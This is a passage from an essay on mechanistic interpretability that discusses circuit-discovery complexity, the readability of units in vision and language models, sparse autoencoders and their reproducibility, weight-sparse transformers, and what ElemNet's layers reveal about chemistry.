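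Size and interaction together seem to make the meaning of parts hard to read. Søgaard would still blame size, because a short chain of nonlinear steps is easy to follow and only a long one is hard. But a chain of linear steps, however long, is equivalent to one readable weighted sum, so length makes a chain harder to follow only when the steps are nonlinear.

The experiments on small networks also show that size alone doesn't determine whether units are readable. The two skull networks were the same size, yet only the evolved one had readable units. The XOR networks are small enough for a person to work through all four inputs by hand, so they are not inference-opaque. Yet one of them had about 45,500 explanations, which left open what its units stand for.

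### The cost of finding the right group

If a content is spread across several units, researchers have to find those units, perhaps with a method that avoids trying every combination. Researchers use complexity theory to study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, and to show when a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied it to the search for circuits.

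A hypothetical network shows where the difficulty comes from. Six hidden units, A to F, are all active for a certain input and send signals to six more units, numbered 1 to 6. A numbered unit turns on if it receives at least one signal. The output turns on only if all six numbered units are on.

| Unit | Sends signals to |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 4 |
| D | 2, 5 |
| E | 3, 6 |
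| F | 1, 5 |

Suppose we want the smallest group of lettered units that keeps the output on when we zero the others. The answer is A and B, which we could find by trying all 63 groups. For larger networks, this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve a huge class of other search problems quickly, and computer scientists have long doubted that such a method exists.

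Adolfi and colleagues proved that many questions about circuits are hard in this sense even for ordinary feed-forward networks, and that many stay hard when an approximate answer would do. They also used parameterized complexity theory, which asks whether a problem becomes manageable if some quantity, such as the size of the circuit, is small. For example, a search for a group of ten units among 307,200 would take about 2 × 10⁴⁸ tests if it tried every group. A method that needed only 2¹⁰ × 307,200 tests, or about 315 million, would remain practical for much larger networks as long as the group stayed small. For many of the questions, Adolfi and colleagues found that keeping such quantities small does not remove the difficulty.

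They also proved that some more modest questions can be answered efficiently. For example, to find every unit that is active for all the pictures in one set and none in another, a researcher runs each picture through the network once and compares which units were active. A thousand pictures take a thousand runs, however many groups of units the network has.

Finding a group in which removing any single unit turns the output off also takes fairly few tests. A researcher deletes units one at a time, puts back any whose removal turns the output off, and repeats until a full round deletes nothing. Six units require at most 21 tests. In the invented network, working from A to F leaves C, D and E, while working from F to A leaves A and B. Both groups meet the requirement, although they share no units and only the second is the smallest. A researcher who used this method once would get a correct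 circuit but might wrongly conclude that the other units have no part in the behavior.

The discussion so far concerns a single input, and one run is enough to check a proposed group on it. If the group must work for every possible input, even checking it may be infeasible. A grid of 28 by 28 points, each black or white, can form about 10²³⁶ different pictures. Researchers therefore test circuits on samples, as Arora and colleagues did with 40 new pairs of sentences, and their results apply to inputs like those in the sample.

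Hardness proofs concern the worst case. They imply that any method will be slow or wrong for some networks, but trained networks may not be among them. The verb-agreement circuits are some evidence that useful groups can be easy to find in practice, although nobody has shown that they are the smallest possible. Worst-case hardness also doesn't stop researchers from proving things about particular circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

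Complexity results don't support the argument from distribution, even though they describe something definite that nobody can find. Every working network has a smallest group of units that preserves a given output, but this follows from the definition of such a group and doesn't show what its members represent, if anything. In the invented network, A and B would still be the right answer if the numbered units stood for nothing in the world.

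### Are units in larger vision models easier to read?

Whether real networks become harder to read as they grow has to be measured. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had reasons to expect that larger models and datasets would make units easier to read. Models trained on more data make decisions more like those of people, so their units might detect things that people recognize. Larger models also have more units, which could reduce the need for superposition.

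The study tested 767 units from nine image models. The smallest model, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), contains the unit for cats and cars and has 6.8 million parameters. The largest has 89 million. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

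When the reference images were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, though slightly less often for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. In each of two pairs of models with the same design, one model was trained on about one million images and the other on 400 million, and the extra data made little difference. The models' accuracy at classifying photographs ranged from about 60% to 85% and did not predict how well people understood their units.

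The 80% figure is for the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in a large collection. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and performance dropped sharply. The units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions. The Goodfire descriptions of a language model worked down to the 97th percentile, but AI agents had written those after running their own experiments on each unit. Some of the drop in people's performance may therefore reflect how little a person can learn from 18 pictures.

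Cost also limited the study. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing a network of 307,200 units would cost about $1.1 million. That is expensive, but the cost grows only in proportion to the number of units.

Even the largest of these models is small by current standards. A flat average could also hide some units becoming clearer with scale while others become less clear. There is slight evidence of this in the models trained on 400 million images, whose later layers were easier to read than their early ones. The same designs trained on a million images showed a much weaker pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on more data may make the later layers easier to read and the early ones harder.

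### Units that recur across models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, published in June 2026, reports such a split. It examines "Rosetta neurons", units that respond alike in separately trained models. The researchers gave two models the same inputs and calculated the correlation between each unit in one and each unit in the other. Two units count as a match if each is the other's most strongly correlated unit. With up to two million units per model, this requires trillions of comparisons, which is feasible because the method compares only pairs of units, not larger groups.

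The language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5) and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. The vision models came from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families, with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and the researchers matched them with image generators. In both cases, the number of recurring units R followed a power law in the number of units N:

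R = cNᵅ

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, and c depends on the models. With an exponent of 1, the number of recurring units would grow in proportion to the total number of units. At 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share falls to 40% of what it was.

The clearest figures compare two training runs of the same Pythia model at five sizes.

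| Parameters | Units | Recurring units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Here the exponent is 0.68. Models of all five sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so longer training of the larger models doesn't explain the trend. The exponent fell early in training, from 1.11 after 2 billion tokens to 0.69 after about 50 billion, and then stayed almost constant.

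These figures bear on Duede's objection that retraining would change what units represent. In the largest of these models, thousands of units had a counterpart after retraining, far more than the 106 matches between untrained networks of that size. What those units represent is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But about 93,000 units in that model had no counterpart, compared with about 2,600 in the smallest. The largest model has ten times as many recurring units as the smallest, but a randomly chosen unit is less likely to be one of them.

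A unit can lack a match even when the other network contains the same content. Suppose a large model and its counterpart each have three near-copies of a unit for dates. The best-match rule might pair only one from each side, so the share of recurring units would fall even though the content recurs. The researchers partly addressed this by also accepting pairs in which each unit is among the other's top few matches. This raised the counts but left the exponents in a similar range.

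### Why the recurring share might shrink

The researchers explain the power law with a model of how a network divides its capacity. They rank features by importance and assume that importance falls off as r^(−β), where r is the rank and β is greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score s, which measures how far one unit responds to that feature instead of to others mixed in with it. The network is supposed to maximize the sum of importance × log(1 + s) over all features, while the total of the scores can grow only in proportion to the number of units. Because of the logarithm, making a clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. The best division is

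s = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and 0 for the rest. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β), and so does the number of features clean enough to recur. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4.

If β is 2, the cutoff is 100, and a feature recurs when its score is at least 3, then the top 50 features recur and the tenth feature has a score of 99. With about four times as many units, the cutoff rises to 200, the top 100 features recur, and the tenth feature's score rises to 399. Twice as many features now recur, but they make up half as large a share of the units. The features that already recurred have become cleaner, while the rest stay mixed and keep growing in number.

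This account is neat, but it assumes that networks of every size have more features than units. It therefore shows only that superposition could produce the observed pattern, and does not test that explanation against rivals such as Cammarata's.

The results did support the model's prediction about cleaner units. For language models, the researchers compared each unit's outgoing weights with the language model's internal representation of every item in its vocabulary, and measured how far a few items stood out from the rest. In Pythia, the average for recurring units rose with model size, while the average for other units stayed near zero. For one family of vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most strongly activated each unit showed a single coherent feature. The proportion of units that passed this test rose with model size among recurring units and fell among the others.

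The researchers acknowledge that both measures are proxies. A unit can have a clear function without raising the probability of only a few words. For example, a unit that detects legal language might make hundreds of words slightly more likely and score near zero. So the low scores do not necessarily conflict with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of poles in a much larger language model have one main function.

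Recurring units in larger Pythia models also responded more often to specialized text, especially code and mathematics. The researchers used the activations of one recurring unit, which responds to the programming language JavaScript, to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several languages. This scored 0.98, where 1 means finding all the JavaScript and nothing else. A non-recurring unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for choosing at random. The 0.98 is impressive for a single unit, but it is only one case, and the researchers picked that unit because it was selective.

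Recurring units may also reflect the training data more than the world. In the smallest language models, the passages that activate these units include a link to a Facebook page and a list of dated forum comments. Two models trained on similar web pages could both develop units for such things. Content that recurs after retraining is stable, but the contents of a fine-grained model must also match its target.

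One-to-one matching compares only single units, so it could miss features that two networks share. Two large networks could encode the same features along directions at different angles to their units, as the pentagon network does before and after its rotation. Many of the 93,000 unmatched units could then carry shared features, and finding them would require comparing directions instead of units.

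## Replacing units with learned features or sparser networks

If large networks store features as the pentagon network does, in directions that run across several units, researchers should interpret those directions instead of individual units. They now train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find candidate directions. Another approach is to train the original network with so few connections that its units become easier to read.

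### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations of one layer, rewrites them as a few active items from a very long list, and then rebuilds the activations from those few items. Each item on the list is a learned feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

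x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of the layer's activations, one number per unit. The first line is the encoder. For each learned feature, it computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a bias, and applies a function σ, such as max(0, …), that turns most of the results into zeros. The nonzero numbers in f are the strengths of the active features. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, sums the results, and adds another bias to produce x̂, the reconstruction of x.

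Training adjusts the weights and biases to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity term, adds up the strengths of all m features, and λ sets how much it counts. Without some pressure toward sparsity, an autoencoder with more features than the layer has units could copy the activations. A popular newer design, TopK, drops the sparsity term and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

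Suppose a layer has three units with activations 3, 10 and 8. The autoencoder has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) for legal text and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for French, along with many others that are inactive here. Legal text at strength 5 contributes (3, 4, 0), and French at strength 10 contributes (0, 6, 8). These add up to (3, 10, 8), so the reconstruction error is zero and the loss is 15λ. Of the second unit's activation of 10, 4 comes from legal text and 6 from French, which nobody could tell from the unit alone.

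A list with one feature per unit would also rebuild the activations perfectly, but its penalty would be 21λ. Using only French, at strength 12.4, would give a penalty of 12.4λ and leave a squared error of about 19.2. That is the better choice if λ is above 7.4. Which features are active therefore depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

Nothing in the loss refers to law or French. As with units, researchers add the labels afterward.

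### Early results

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers scaled up the method. In 2023, they trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on a single-layer language model. In 2024, they trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers pushed Claude's activations along that feature's direction, Claude talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge. This is evidence that the direction affects the output, although Grindrod notes that such demonstrations usually need a stronger activation than the feature would normally reach.

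Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested whether people find directions easier to understand than units. They recruited 560 people for a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' task, in which people compare new photographs with a set of images that activate a unit strongly and a set that activate it weakly. They compared 80 units of the image classifier ResNet-50 with 80 directions.

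The directions came from matrix factorization, an older method related to the sparse autoencoder. For each unit, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and approximated the layer's activations on those images as combinations of ten directions, using no negative numbers. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

| Experiment | Correct for units | Correct for directions |
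|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Sets matched for subject matter | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Synthetic images added | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The second experiment is the most convincing. In the first, a participant could sometimes choose correctly just by noticing that only one set showed monkeys. The second made this harder by matching the subjects of the two sets, though the researchers could not match all of them equally well. The advantage of directions was greatest in the deeper layers.

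Colin and colleagues call their test a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without knowing why they belong together. The improvement is also modest, and more recent evidence has narrowed the gap between single units and learned features. Circuits of single units can be about as small as circuits of learned features, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that parts language models already have are nearly as interpretable as learned features.

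### Training the same autoencoder twice

If a sparse autoencoder finds contents that were already in the network, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights.

The order of the features on each list is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs every feature in one autoencoder with a different feature in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible on average. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

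Two autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were hard to describe, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A researcher who had trained only the other autoencoder would not have found it.

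Longer feature lists reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Autoencoders with the older sparsity term overlapped more than TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies with shorter lists had found that over 90% of features in GPT-2 were shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined what distinguishes features that recur from those that don't. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42% because the studies used different models, list lengths and matching rules.

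Deleting stable features, those that recur, harmed both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable features. The larger number roughly compensates for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tend to concern spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

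In each run, the unstable features occupy nearly the same region of the layer's possible activations but divide it up differently, so they are not simply noise. Similarly, two lines at right angles on a sheet of paper can point in any direction and still define the same sheet. When Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with features confined to such a region, autoencoders found the region but not the features. The units of a linear layer have the same ambiguity, since "mammal" and "flies" could be rotated into two mixtures. Replacing units with learned features removes this ambiguity for only some contents.

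### Is there one correct list of features?

A feature that recurs in every run could still be a poor choice of part to divide a model into. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features can be split into simpler ones).

One way to test whether an autoencoder's features are complete is to add features from a larger autoencoder trained on the same layer. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller autoencoder was missing something. In a test on GPT-2, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had 657 with no close counterpart in one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstruction, so its set of features was incomplete.

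A longer list brings a different problem, because its features can be partly broken down into simpler items. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder to rebuild the directions of 49,152 features from only 2,304 such items, using about four per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into items such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the items, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the items accounted for only 55.47% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully capture the original features.

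The sparsity penalty helps explain why learned features combine properties that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents color and shape in perpendicular directions, with three colors and three shapes. With a list of six features, one for each color and shape, a blue square activates two features at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. With a list of nine features, one for each combination, it activates only "blue square". That feature's direction runs diagonally between the directions for blue and square, so a strength of 1.41 is enough, and the penalty is 1.41λ. The longer list therefore has a lower loss, even though the network treats color and shape as independent.

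The sparsity term can make an autoencoder activate the wrong features even if it has learned all the right directions. In the pentagon network, features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same activations as feature 2 at strength 0.62. The sparsity penalty is 2λ for the first combination and 0.62λ for the second, so an ideal autoencoder would always activate feature 2, even when features 1 and 3 were the ones present.

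Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and they remain unsure whether a canonical set of features exists. They advise choosing the number of features to suit the task. This is sensible for someone who wants a useful tool, but it fits poorly with the fine-grained view. Unlike a regression, which has a definite number of terms, the network has a part for Einstein or only parts for scientists, fame and Germany depending on what the researcher chooses.

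### Controls with random networks and random directions

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared learned features from trained and untrained networks. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new passages activated that feature.

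The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions did noticeably worse for the smallest models. A third version, which gave a word new random numbers each time it appeared, scored near chance, so the test can detect a complete absence of structure.

The random networks had learned nothing, but they still turned each word into a consistent pattern of activations. The autoencoders found those patterns, yielding features for single words such as "trainers", "papers" and "small". These features have definite content, but it was already in the input. Autoencoders for the trained models also found features that respond to many different words on one subject, such as economic development. Heap and colleagues confirmed the difference by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later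 layers only in the trained models. They conclude only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders have found something learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs of autoencoder on artificial activations for 100 units, made by combining 3,200 known directions with about 20 present at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 features. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions, and one recovered only 3. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

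Twenty active features in 100 units is very crowded, so this test may be harder than the real task. But TopK's result was near-perfect when all directions were equally common, so the information was available. The other three designs missed it even though they reconstructed the activations fairly well. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a list of features is the right one.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that stayed partly random, using a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. The partly random versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, on how well descriptions fit. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on how well single features track known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on how precisely changing features edits the model's output.

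These versions were not all equally random. In one, the features' directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Within that limit, training could still give a direction a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this layer would typically overlap by only about 0.02. So a "mostly random" feature can still contain a good deal that it learned in training. The comparison shows a weakness in the usual tests, which barely detect the difference, more than it shows that learned features are arbitrary.

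### Reading a feature's role from its weights

Most descriptions of learned features are based on the text that activates them. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead compared each feature's weights with those of the language model. The encoder weights show which words tend to turn the feature on, and the decoder direction shows which words the feature makes more likely in the output.

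Liu and Deng classified a feature as "semantic" if its top ten words were spelled alike, if the model represented those words similarly, and if the feature's effect was concentrated on a small part of the vocabulary. On average across layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B met all three conditions on the output side. These percentages depend on the cutoffs, each of which was set so that half the features in one chosen layer would pass it, so they don't estimate how many features are meaningful. The spelling condition also excludes features that promote words related in meaning but spelled differently, such as "judge", "verdict" and "appeal".

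The pattern across layers depends less on the cutoffs. In the Gemma models, semantic features are most common in the first and last layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognize particular input words are common in the early layers but almost disappear after the first third of the model. Features that promote particular output words rise from nearly none to over half.

Many of the remaining features appear to have a different function. Some affect which other words the model draws on when it processes a given word, and others affect how strongly it draws on the current word when it processes later ones. Removing a feature of the first kind changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature without that role. An accurate description of the text that activates such a feature could still miss what the feature does.

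This helps anyone who wants to understand the network, because a role can be definite and testable without being a topic. It supports the fine-grained view much less, because a role such as "makes the model attend to the sentence's subject when processing this word" describes how the model processes text and doesn't correspond to anything in the text's subject matter.

### Networks with few connections

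All the difficulties so far come from adding a second network to explain the first. An alternative is to train the first network to be easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a November 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that language models trained with most of their weights at zero contain circuits that people can interpret.

The two-unit example of mammals and flying animals suggests why this might work. In the readable version, a later unit that depends on whether the animal is a mammal needs one connection. After the rotation, it needs two, because both units carry part of the information. Limiting the number of connections therefore favors the readable version, whereas in an ordinary network neither version has an advantage. The limit also discourages superposition, because writing a feature across 50 units and reading it back takes 100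 nonzero weights, compared with two for a feature that has its own unit.

But having few connections doesn't guarantee that a unit is meaningful. In the code for six animals, "mammal" connects to wolf, cow and fruit bat, and its shuffled replacement also has three connections, to cow, owl and salmon. Sparsity favors "mammal" only if something later in the network depends on whether the animal is a mammal. Then one connection is enough in the readable code, while no weighted sum of the shuffled units separates the mammals from the rest.

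A network with most of its weights fixed at zero is less capable than an ordinary one with the same number of units, because it can compute fewer things. Making it wider compensates, but requires much more computation. Two ordinary layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them. If each unit in the second layer may keep only ten incoming connections, both layers need 100,000 units to have a million nonzero weights. The full table of weights then has ten billion entries, so a computer that stores and multiplies all of them, including the zeros, does 10,000 times as much work. Software that skips the zeros can avoid some of this work, but standard AI chips are built to multiply full tables.

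A readable sparse network is a different network from the ordinary one people wanted to explain, and it might work differently inside even if both predict the same text. The two skull networks, for example, produced identical pictures from very different units.

Researchers have begun to look below the level of units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes its claim about single weights, which Kieval considered the least meaningful parts of a network. The paper cites a 2026 LessWrong forum post whose title is a warning that sparse circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

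### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who works on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that the field was assuming more than its evidence supported. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. If the strong claim were true and each direction also had a single meaning that a person could understand in isolation, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network. Smith considers the weak claim well supported but thinks networks probably can't be completely described this way.

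Part of the problem is deciding what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" might be one simple concept or a compound of breeds, and there is no obvious way to decide whether a network should have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both. Adding more features doesn't help, because in the limit an autoencoder could have one for every example in its training data, which would let it reconstruct them all without explaining anything.

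Some parts may also have a definite role in the computation but no meaning outside it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which matches nothing in the program's input or output. A person can understand the counter only by understanding the program. The features that direct attention are a partial example from real models.

Smith adds that a feature's meaning depends on how the model uses it, which can vary. In small Pythia models, several features marked nouns as singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but the text that most strongly activated these features suggested a more specific meaning. Neither description is simply wrong, but a catalog with one fixed label per feature would have to omit one.

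The most far-reaching objection is that a system can have knowledge that no part of it represents. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions found better results for that move, yet the program may not represent that reason anywhere. Similarly, a network could follow the rule for moving a knight through many small computations, none of which represents the rule.

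As Smith says, the argument does not count against using sparse autoencoders to find particular features. One good example is enough evidence that a model represents deception, but proving that a model is safe by checking every feature requires a complete list. The fine-grained view is closer to the second case, since it requires most of a model's parts to have contents.

### From units to features

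The argument from distribution started from the assumption that each unit stands for something. Readers can easily assume the same about learned features, because an autoencoder produces a list of them and each one seems to need only a label.

Grindrod uses an analogy to show why the list alone proves nothing. Suppose someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips. Some strips would be identical, and one could rebuild many words by recombining them. A strip that many words share captures something they have in common, but only in their font and page layout, not in their meaning. Similarly, an autoencoder can rebuild activations from parts that have no meaning of their own.

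Unlike strips of paper, learned features are often interpretable. Grindrod accepts this as some evidence that they are meaningful, but the results with random networks weaken that evidence. A feature would be stronger evidence if it reappeared with different seeds, responded to more than a single word, and had an effect that the proposed content predicts and rival contents do not. Some features do well on at least one of these tests. Researchers repeat the mistake in the argument from distribution when they take a long list of features as proof of detailed contents, but not when they check each feature in this way, because they are then treating its content as a hypothesis.

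Single units can pass similar tests. Some, for example, recur across separately trained models. So choosing a different part to interpret doesn't by itself determine what that part represents. In a scientific model, features also have to match what the model describes, such as proteins.

### Do learned features undermine holism?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether meanings have parts. According to holism, what a word means depends on its relations to many other words. Grindrod and colleagues argued that language models fit this picture, because they represent a word by its position relative to other words. On this view, "king" means what it does partly because it lies near "queen" and "prince". Learned features suggest a rival account, in which "king" is built from simpler meanings such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

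Grindrod argues that the features researchers find don't look like such building blocks. For the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from near the beginning of *Moby-Dick*, Anthropic's 2023 autoencoder has four noticeably active features. They respond to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and verbs involving the body. Most of the meaning comes from the "grow" feature, which is no simpler than the word it is meant to explain. Grindrod chose this example because so few features were active, which should have favored the building-block account.

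A random sample of features from Gemma-2-2B also doesn't support the idea that features are basic ingredients of other meanings. It includes references to salt, air conditioning systems and video compression standards, which are too specific for that role. Grindrod concludes that learned features are more like extra words in the same web of similarities, so they don't undermine holism.

This requires a definite set of features, but there are infinitely many directions between any two. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. That is plausible for this pair, but it rests on intuition, and the unstable features in GPT-2 suggest that it may not hold everywhere. In the regions where those features lie, different runs produce different directions, and no evidence so far shows that one of them is right.

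Holism avoids one of the problems with units. Rotating a layer changes what every unit responds to but preserves all the distances between activation patterns. If meaning consists in similarity to other patterns, the rotation that mixed "mammal" with "flies" changed no meanings. On this view, though, meanings belong to the arrangement of patterns as a whole, which is close to Duede's 2025 view and doesn't support reading a network part by part. The network's behavior doesn't completely determine even this arrangement. Stretching a linear layer along some directions also leaves the output the same if the next layer undoes the stretch, but it may change a word's nearest neighbors.

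## What models used in science reveal about their targets

A unit can have a well-tested role in a network without representing anything in the network's target. This is hard to check in a language model, because its training text covers so many subjects that the target isn't obvious. Models of materials, proteins and planets have clearer targets, which scientists already know a lot about. Chemists, for example, had the periodic table long before anyone trained a network on compounds, so they can compare what they find in a network with independent facts.

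### Chemical groups in ElemNet

ElemNet (Jha, Ward and colleagues, 2018) is a network that predicts a compound's formation enthalpy, the energy absorbed or released when the compound forms from its elements. The more negative the value, the more stable the compound. The network's only input is the proportions of 86 elements in the compound. Table salt, for example, is 0.5 for sodium, 0.5 for chlorine and 0 for the other 84. The input doesn't include the elements' positions in the periodic table. The network has 16 hidden layers with 6,944 units in total.

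ElemNet's average error on compounds outside its training data was 0.050 electron volts per atom. The best conventional method had an average error of 0.157 with the same inputs and 0.071 with 145 physical attributes instead. The researchers also trained a version of ElemNet without the 561 compounds in their data that contain both titanium and oxygen. Its average error on those compounds was 0.138, compared with 0.198 for the conventional method with physical attributes. This version can't have memorized the values for those compounds, so it must have learned something about titanium and oxygen from compounds that contain only one of them.

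To find out what the network had learned, the researchers ran single elements through it and recorded the activations in layers 1, 2 and 8. For each layer, they reduced each element's activations to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and plotted the element as a point.

On the map of layer 1, elements from the same column of the periodic table lie close together. Hydrogen, lithium, sodium, potassium, rubidium and cesium appear in the same order as in their column. By layer 8 these patterns have almost disappeared. Jha and colleagues suspected that later layers have more to do with how elements interact, so they also mapped compounds of one metal atom with one atom of sulfur or chlorine. In layer 2, compounds like lithium chloride lie closest to compounds like magnesium sulfide. The two kinds share no elements, but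 both are charge-balanced, meaning the metal gives up as many electrons as the other element takes. The pattern in layer 8 is messier, with barium sulfide far from calcium sulfide.

Jha and colleagues concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". They compared it to image networks, in which each layer is supposed to learn more complex features than the one before.

### Duede's objection to the maps

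*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* uses ElemNet as an example of reading too much into a network. In their explanation, Jha and colleagues assume that the early layers have contents for the later ones to combine. Duede rejects this assumption in every appeal to composition. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before, but transforming numbers is not the same as combining concepts. Duede compares this to a photograph of a painting of an orchard, which keeps some information about the orchard but represents the painting.

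The objection is stronger against the later layers than against the first. ElemNet's input gives each element its own position and treats all elements alike, so in an untrained network any two elements would be about equally far apart. The clusters in layer 1 must therefore come from training. The researchers had also removed pure elements from the training data, because their formation enthalpy is zero by definition, so the network could only have learned the similarity of sodium and potassium from how their compounds behave.

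The maps of compounds are weaker evidence. In layer 1, compounds like lithium chloride lie closer to compounds like magnesium chloride than to compounds like magnesium sulfide. But the first two kinds are both at least half chlorine, so an untrained network would probably show the same thing. Shared elements can't explain the change in layer 2. Charge balance might, but Jha and colleagues point out that charge-balanced compounds should also have more negative formation enthalpies, so the layer might just be grouping compounds by the enthalpy that the network is about to predict. Testing compounds that are charge-balanced but only weakly stable would help to distinguish these explanations.

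None of this evidence is about single units. Principal component analysis gives the same map however one rotates a layer's activations, so the map would look just as orderly if no single unit had a meaning. But layer 1 could be read unit by unit, as Hinton read the family-tree network. A researcher could write a unit's 86 weights onto a periodic table and check whether the large ones fall in one column.

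### Testing ElemNet from the outside

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *XElemNet*, left the layers alone and tested the whole model on valency, the number of electrons that an atom usually gives up or takes. If one element gives up u electrons per atom and the other takes v, the first should make up this fraction of the atoms in a stable compound:

x = v / (u + v)

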